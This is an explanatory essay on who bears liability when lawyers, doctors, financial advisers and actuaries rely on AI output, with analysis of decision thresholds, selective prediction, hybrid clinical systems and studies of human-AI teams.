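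States have begun to address AI in their rules for legal work. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its court rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities exist and are cited accurately. California's bar has proposed a broader rule that would require lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" on any AI output used for a client, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The rule would cover an estimated probability of winning as well as a citation, but the draft gives no method for verifying a probability.

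It is unclear whether any of this changes behaviour. Garner, a columnist on legal writing, notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations.

### England and Wales

The duty is much the same in England and Wales. In June 2025, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, the High Court told lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources before relying on it. In a case heard alongside it, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself, and his solicitor relied on it. The judges listed sanctions up to contempt of court and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps, so the responsibility doesn't rest only on the individual who signs.

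The warning has not ended the problem. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports at least 25 affected court cases in England and Wales this year, including a £16 million oil dispute in which a barrister relied on an invented ruling. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October.

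A lawyer can break the rule without opening a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor recently cited a non-existent precedent, which apparently came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

### When a doctor follows bad advice, or ignores good advice

A doctor is normally negligent if their care falls below that of a reasonably competent doctor and this harms the patient. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to AI advice under American law. The table shows the cases in which the doctor's choice harms the patient.

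| The AI recommends | Its advice is | The doctor | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Overrides it | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows it | No |
| Unusual care | Right | Overrides it | No |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Follows it | Yes |

In every row, the legal outcome depends on whether the doctor provided standard care, whatever the AI advised. This gives doctors a reason to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway and to ignore it when it suggests something better but unfamiliar. This incentive would change if using AI became part of standard care.

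Juries may be more tolerant of doctors who follow AI than the table suggests. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge such cases as jurors. They judged doctors more reasonable for following AI advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection.

Courts have decided few relevant cases. When Mello and Guha reviewed American liability for health-care AI in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, they had to draw largely on disputes about older kinds of software. Many malpractice claims settle privately, so the lack of judgments doesn't show that no patient has been harmed.

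The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American licensing authorities, advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. They should be able to explain why they followed or didn't follow the advice.

Three recent state laws also treat review by a professional as the safeguard. Since January 2025, California has required health providers to label AI-generated messages about a patient's condition, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell the patient. Illinois went further that year and barred AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care, though a licensed therapist may approve a treatment plan drafted by AI. In the trials of planted errors, professional review often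 failed.

### Financial advisers and actuaries

Financial advice drafted by a model must meet the same standards as any other financial advice. An American broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the client's best interest, and an investment adviser owes the client a fiduciary duty. FINRA, which regulates brokers, reminded firms in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority takes a similar view. The European Union's securities regulator said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

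Eric, the client, has a mortgage to repay in a year. An adviser who put 80% of his savings into stocks could not defend the choice by pointing to the model's answer. The adviser would need to show that the recommendation suited Eric's circumstances, and a file containing only a questionnaire and a chatbot's portfolio would probably not show that.

In the best-known early American enforcement cases, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 in March 2024 to settle charges that they had made false claims about using AI. These cases show that regulators will punish exaggeration, but not how they would treat an adviser who passed on a model's bad advice in good faith.

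Actuaries, who estimate risks for insurers and pension funds, have a more precise rule about tools they can't fully inspect. ASOP No. 56, an American actuarial standard on modelling that predates ChatGPT, covers actuaries who rely on someone else's model and have limited ability to understand how it works. They should disclose how much they rely on it and make a reasonable attempt to learn its intended purpose, general operation, main sensitivities, strengths and limitations.

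If the standard covers commercial chatbots, an actuary would struggle to learn a chatbot's main sensitivities from what its developer publishes, but could test for them, for example by changing one fact at a time and recording how the estimate moves. The rule is more realistic than a requirement that professionals verify everything, because it allows for the times they can't and requires them to tell the client.

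### What developers and insurers will cover

Developers' contracts shift risk to the user. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI told users to check output for accuracy and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. It also capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater. Its October 2025 usage policies forbade using the service for tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Courts don't always enforce such terms in full, and consumer law in Britain and the EU limits them. A law firm or hospital may be able to negotiate better terms.

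The EU has moved some of the risk to developers. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and the maker can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the defect exists. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss. It could help a patient injured by a faulty system, but not an investor with an unsuitable portfolio or a client who lost a case. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

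Professional insurance usually covers negligence whatever its cause, so an ordinary policy may cover a mistake made with AI even if it doesn't mention AI. Some insurers are moving to exclude such claims. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion for claims arising from AI, to use in policies that include professional liability. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers in January 2026, but these are for general business liability policies, which are separate from professional liability cover. Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI failures.

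Solicitors in England and Wales have more protection, because their regulator sets minimum terms for compulsory insurance and limits what insurers can exclude. As of 2025, the permitted exclusions did not include AI. Professionals elsewhere have reason to check the exclusions when they renew a policy, because a firm could be fully liable for a model's error and have no cover for it.

### Is this a fair way to divide the risk?

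There is a good case for holding the signer responsible. A harmed client knows whom to sue and doesn't have to work out whether the model, the search or the prompt was at fault. The professional is also the last person who can stop an error, and will take more care if it costs them money. Sobel and colleagues argue that courts should treat a bad citation the same way whether a person or a model produced it, which also saves judges from having to investigate how each lawyer works.

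The objection is that the signer is held responsible for defects that only the developer can find or fix. Magesh and colleagues note that commercial legal tools are hard to assess because their design is closed. In early 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in its research tool "to nearly zero". The researchers found hallucinations in about one answer in three. A lawyer who believed the company would have checked less, and would have had no defence under *Farris*.

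Which view is more convincing depends on whether the signer can check the output. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a few minutes and get a definite answer, so it is fair to hold Howe responsible for not doing so. A doctor can't check a particular patient's 30% risk of sepsis this way, because testing the model's estimates requires records of many patients, which a hospital or a developer can compile much more easily than the doctor who signs the chart.

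## Which parts of a professional judgement can be delegated?

A doctor who can't verify an estimated 30% risk of sepsis may still be able to tell whether the estimate is good enough to act on. That depends on how far the estimate is from the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting.

### How accurate does an estimate have to be?

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient for an infection she may not have. Call the chance that she has it p, the cost of treating her needlessly C, and the net benefit of treating her if she is ill B. Treatment is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

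p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the doctor should treat when:

p > C ÷ (C + B)

If the benefit is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%.

If the true risk is 8% and a model estimates 3%, the doctor withholds a treatment that the patient should have. If the true risk is 80% and the model estimates 60%, the doctor still treats the patient and the error does no harm. Yet the second error adds 16 times as much to the expected Brier score (0.20² = 0.04, compared with 0.05² = 0.0025). How much error a professional can tolerate therefore depends on the case, and a good average score isn't enough to show that a model's errors are tolerable.

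The threshold also depends on the patient. If she minds needless treatment twice as much, it rises to 2 ÷ 22, or 9%, and she should refuse treatment at a true risk of 8%. The formula can be used in reverse to infer what someone values from the threshold they choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

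Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, caution that this formula is for deciding whether to treat a disease the patient may already have. For a drug that prevents a future event, they calculate the threshold by dividing the harm of treatment by the share of events it prevents. If a blood thinner seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots, and that harm is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of a new clot exceeds 2.5%.

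### Five parts of a judgement

A professional judgement involves gathering facts, estimating what is likely, valuing the possible outcomes, deciding, and taking responsibility for the result. The case for delegating each part depends on whether anyone would notice a mistake, whether there is feedback, and whether the part depends on the client's values.

| | Are errors visible? | Does feedback arrive? | Are the client's values needed? |
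|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Mostly, by checking the source, though omissions are harder to spot | Quickly, if someone checks | Rarely |
| Estimating | Seldom in a single case | Yes, but only over many cases | No |
| Valuing outcomes | Only by asking the client | Yes, from the client | Yes |
| Deciding | Only if the estimate and the values are on record | Partly, since nobody sees what the other choice would have led to | Yes |
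| Answering for the result | Often only after a complaint or claim | Late, if at all | Yes, to explain the choice |

Gathering facts is the easiest part to delegate. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for a Los Angeles court (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). The court's lawyers have about four minutes to review each request for judgment against a debtor who hasn't responded. The assistant checks seven legal requirements separately and highlights the supporting passages in the original documents. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They also generally did better than the assistant alone.

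Professionals can delegate estimating probabilities to a system tested on many similar cases, but not valuing the outcomes, although a model can help draft the questions for the client. Once the estimate and the threshold are settled, the decision only requires comparing them. Models often fail to act on their own probabilities, so it is safer to ask for the number and compare it with the threshold separately. Under current rules, the professional is still responsible for the result.

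Feedback seems to help people learn when to trust a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses 74 studies and finds tentative evidence of better results where participants learned the outcomes. AI explanations were associated with better teamwork when people also got feedback, and worse teamwork when they didn't. The studies weren't designed to test this, so the pattern may have other causes.

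### Right once, or right every time?

Even simple fact-gathering can go wrong if a model has to do it hundreds of times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the researchers ran each question six times. From this they calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries at a group, four for each variant.

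| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly and evenly across questions, it would answer a question correctly on all 16 tries only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its actual score is higher because its errors cluster on a few questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and asking again would not expose those errors.

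These figures don't predict error rates in an office. The researchers selected questions that had made at least one model fail, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The selection left no questions about probability. People got only 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody tested whether their answers were consistent.

### Letting the system answer only some cases

A firm doesn't have to delegate every case or none. In selective prediction, a system answers only the cases where its estimated reliability is high enough and sends the rest to a person. Conformal prediction is a way to set the cut-offs using past cases. Here is how it works for predicting whether a court will find a human rights violation, with invented figures:

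1. A model scores several hundred decided cases from 0 to 1 for how likely a violation is.
2. Among the cases where the court found a violation, 90% scored at least 0.55.
3. Among the cases where it found none, 90% scored at most 0.70.
4. For a new case, "violation" therefore remains possible if the score is at least 0.55, and "no violation" remains possible if it is at most 0.70.
5. A score of 0.85 leaves only "violation", so the system gives that answer. A score of 0.60 leaves both, so a lawyer takes the case.

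If new cases resemble the old ones, the answers left will include the correct one about 90% of the time. The answers the system gives on its own can be right less often than that. Suppose it sends 80 of 100 cases to a lawyer because it can't rule out either of two possible answers. None of those 80 counts as a miss, since one of the two answers must be correct. All ten misses that the 90% rate allows could therefore fall among the other 20 cases, and half the system's answers would be wrong.

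In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, the August 2026 study of European human rights cases, Saka found that one method for combining evidence met its 90% target but was wrong in about three-quarters of the cases it answered. Saka dropped that method and added a separate limit on errors among the answered cases.

The study also shows how a mismatch of base rates can ruin calibration. The court had found a violation in 89.8% of cases, which is odds of 8.8 to 1. One of Saka's formulas started from those odds, then compared the model's score for each paragraph of the facts with the same 89.8%. But the language models had scored a sample with equal numbers of violations and non-violations, and nobody had told them to treat 89.8% as neutral. A paragraph that the model scored at 0.70, meaning it leaned towards a violation, therefore counted as evidence against one:

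(0.70 ÷ 0.30) ÷ 8.8 = 0.27

In a case about a father's paternity claim, Claude Opus 4.8 put the overall chance of a violation at 70%, and the court had found one. The formula combined Claude's scores for the nine paragraphs into an estimate of 12%. The score for one of those paragraphs cut the odds of a violation by almost three-quarters.

Saka writes that the mismatch pulled estimates towards "violation", the usual outcome, but in this case it pushed them away from it. In a larger run, the uncorrected formula gave 96% of cases a probability of zero.

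To fix this, Saka first reduced the weight of each paragraph, because paragraphs about the same events aren't independent evidence. With nine paragraphs, each counted for a third as much (1 ÷ √9), which raised the estimate in the paternity case to 69%. Saka then adjusted the combined scores to match known outcomes. A simple average of the paragraph scores gave 79% and would have avoided most of the problem. A doctor who combines a model's estimate with a base rate can make the same mistake, because it is rarely clear what base rate the model has already assumed.

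The repaired system answered 14% of cases and was right in 96.8% of them. An untuned version answered 29% and was right in 85.9% of them, whereas always answering "violation" would have been right in 89.8% of all cases. The error rate for the rarer "no violation" cases exceeded the limit in 46% of the random test splits, although the method was designed to keep such failures to 5%. The language models scored only 200 of the 1,000 cases, so the main result appears to come from a simple word-frequency model.

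A firm can use costs to decide which cases to send for review. If a review costs £200 and a wrong answer costs £10,000, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 2% (£200 ÷ £10,000). This rule, which Saka also gives, assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that the reviewer is always right.

### A language model that reads and a statistical model that calculates

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes a system for children with suspected appendicitis that divides the work differently. A small language model, Llama 3.1, reads the notes and fills in a form with details such as temperature and blood counts. Software deletes impossible values, such as a temperature above 42°C. Gradient-boosted decision trees, the method used to forecast lawsuits, then calculate the risk, and the language model writes a summary for the doctor.

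The researchers trained the trees on 580 children from a hospital in Regensburg and tested the system on 202 other children from the same hospital and 301 from Düsseldorf. The last row of the table shows the result if a doctor had flagged every child.

| | Regensburg: missed cases (of 86) | Regensburg: false alarms (of 116) | Düsseldorf: missed cases (of 230) | Düsseldorf: false alarms (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
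| Hybrid system | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| Flagging every child | 0 | 116 | 0 | 71 |

In Regensburg the hybrid was clearly the best of the three systems. In Düsseldorf it missed 63 fewer cases than GPT-5.5 but raised 33 more false alarms, so it was better if a missed case is at least about half as bad as a false alarm. A missed case is surely at least that bad, because an untreated appendix can burst.

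But flagging every child in Düsseldorf would have caught the 15 cases the hybrid missed, with 28 more false alarms. The hybrid was therefore worth using only if a missed case is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm, and it seems unlikely that people would judge it that way. A lower cut-off might have helped, since the trees produce a continuous score. The language models had to answer yes or no, so nobody knows how well they would have done with a different cut-off.

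The design's main advantage is that a doctor can check the completed form against the notes. In this test, though, the "notes" were hospital data that a language model had turned into prose, and real notes are messier. The risk scores were also poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.167 in Regensburg and 0.096 in Düsseldorf. A hospital would need to recalibrate the scores with its own data before comparing them with a decision threshold.

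### Is language the wrong medium for numbers?

Some researchers think that language models should never do the estimating. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a description always leaves out some of the data, and that no model can recover what is missing. If an insurer's report says only that "losses were higher than expected", even a perfect reader can't work out the amount. They prove a lower limit on the error rate:

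Error rate ≥ (H − 1) ÷ log₂(m − 1)

Here m is the number of possible answers and H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains after reading the description. If there are 16 possible answers and all remain equally likely, H is 4 and the error rate is at least 3 ÷ 3.9, or 77%, however large the model.

The proof is sound, but it applies equally to a doctor or a statistical model given only the description. It doesn't apply when a language model receives the original figures. The authors reply that large records don't fit in a prompt, that the model's habits come from training on prose, and that its answers still vary and can't be traced to particular records. They accept that a language model can pass the calculation to a suitable tool, an arrangement much like the hybrid design. All three authors are affiliated with a company that develops such systems.

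Language models can estimate well when they have the right information or training, which is the strongest evidence against a blanket rule. The best forecasting systems built on them now roughly match superforecasters. In Saka's study, GPT-5.5 used directly had the highest AUROC (0.851), but its lead was within the margin of error.

Training on outcomes also helps. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small medical language models on hospital notes and what later happened to the patients. In their main test, further training for calibration improved the Brier score on all five tasks, for example from 0.032 to 0.015 for death within seven days. But on three of the tasks the AUROC was still 0.58 to 0.64, not much better than chance.

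Vandeventer and colleagues are therefore wrong if they mean that models trained on text can't produce useful probabilities. Their argument is stronger where a professional must reproduce a figure or trace it to its source, as actuaries often must.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

Adding a human reviewer, the usual safeguard, can lower accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports their main results in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23). The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but adding the person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one example from *From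 Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was 73% accurate, the team 69% and the person alone 55%.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI and changes its answers only when they disagree. They show that the two together are more accurate than the AI alone only if the reviewer's overrides are right more often than wrong.

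Their data include 840 readings of heart tracings by medical professionals with a simulated AI. The AI was right 588 times. The professionals correctly overrode it 71 times and wrongly overrode it 102 times, and once reached the right answer after both had been wrong:

588 + 71 + 1 − 102 = 558

The AI alone was 70% accurate, and the team was 66% accurate. The team beat both the AI and the unaided professionals in three of the seven clinical studies, and the AI alone did best in the other four.

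The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, people in all four studies rejected correct advice far more often than they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice (102 times compared with 12 for the heart tracings), which suggests that they trusted the AI too little. Telling such reviewers to be more sceptical would probably make them less accurate.

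### Who should decide?

One view is that **a person should always decide**. Only a person can find out what the client wants and notice a relevant fact missing from the file, and the client can hold that person responsible. But some clients will get a worse decision because the reviewer overrides a better system. This view is most convincing when the client's values could change the choice, as with the patient who has an 8% risk of infection.

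Others would **let the model decide where it is measurably better**. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, ethical and legal reasons aside, a person should be involved at all in such cases. But a model's performance can differ from place to place. The appendicitis system was excellent in Regensburg but worse in Düsseldorf. Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. When the researchers swapped the two halves of the Düsseldorf notes, GPT-5.5 was more accurate than the hybrid (79.7% against 76.4%) but missed 41 cases of appendicitis, while the hybrid missed 17.

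A third approach is to **decide by local testing**. A firm would give the same past cases to its staff, to the model, and to staff working with the model. It would then compare the harm from errors under each arrangement and count how often staff were right to override the model. This seems the best basis for delegating fact-gathering and estimates, because it measures the people, clients and model involved. It can't show how a particular client values the outcomes.

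Local testing also needs more cases than many firms have. If a model makes no errors in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would make no errors in 100 cases about 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 cases without an error. A large hospital could test that many cases of a common condition, but a solicitor working alone would probably need a professional body or an insurer to pool cases from many firms.
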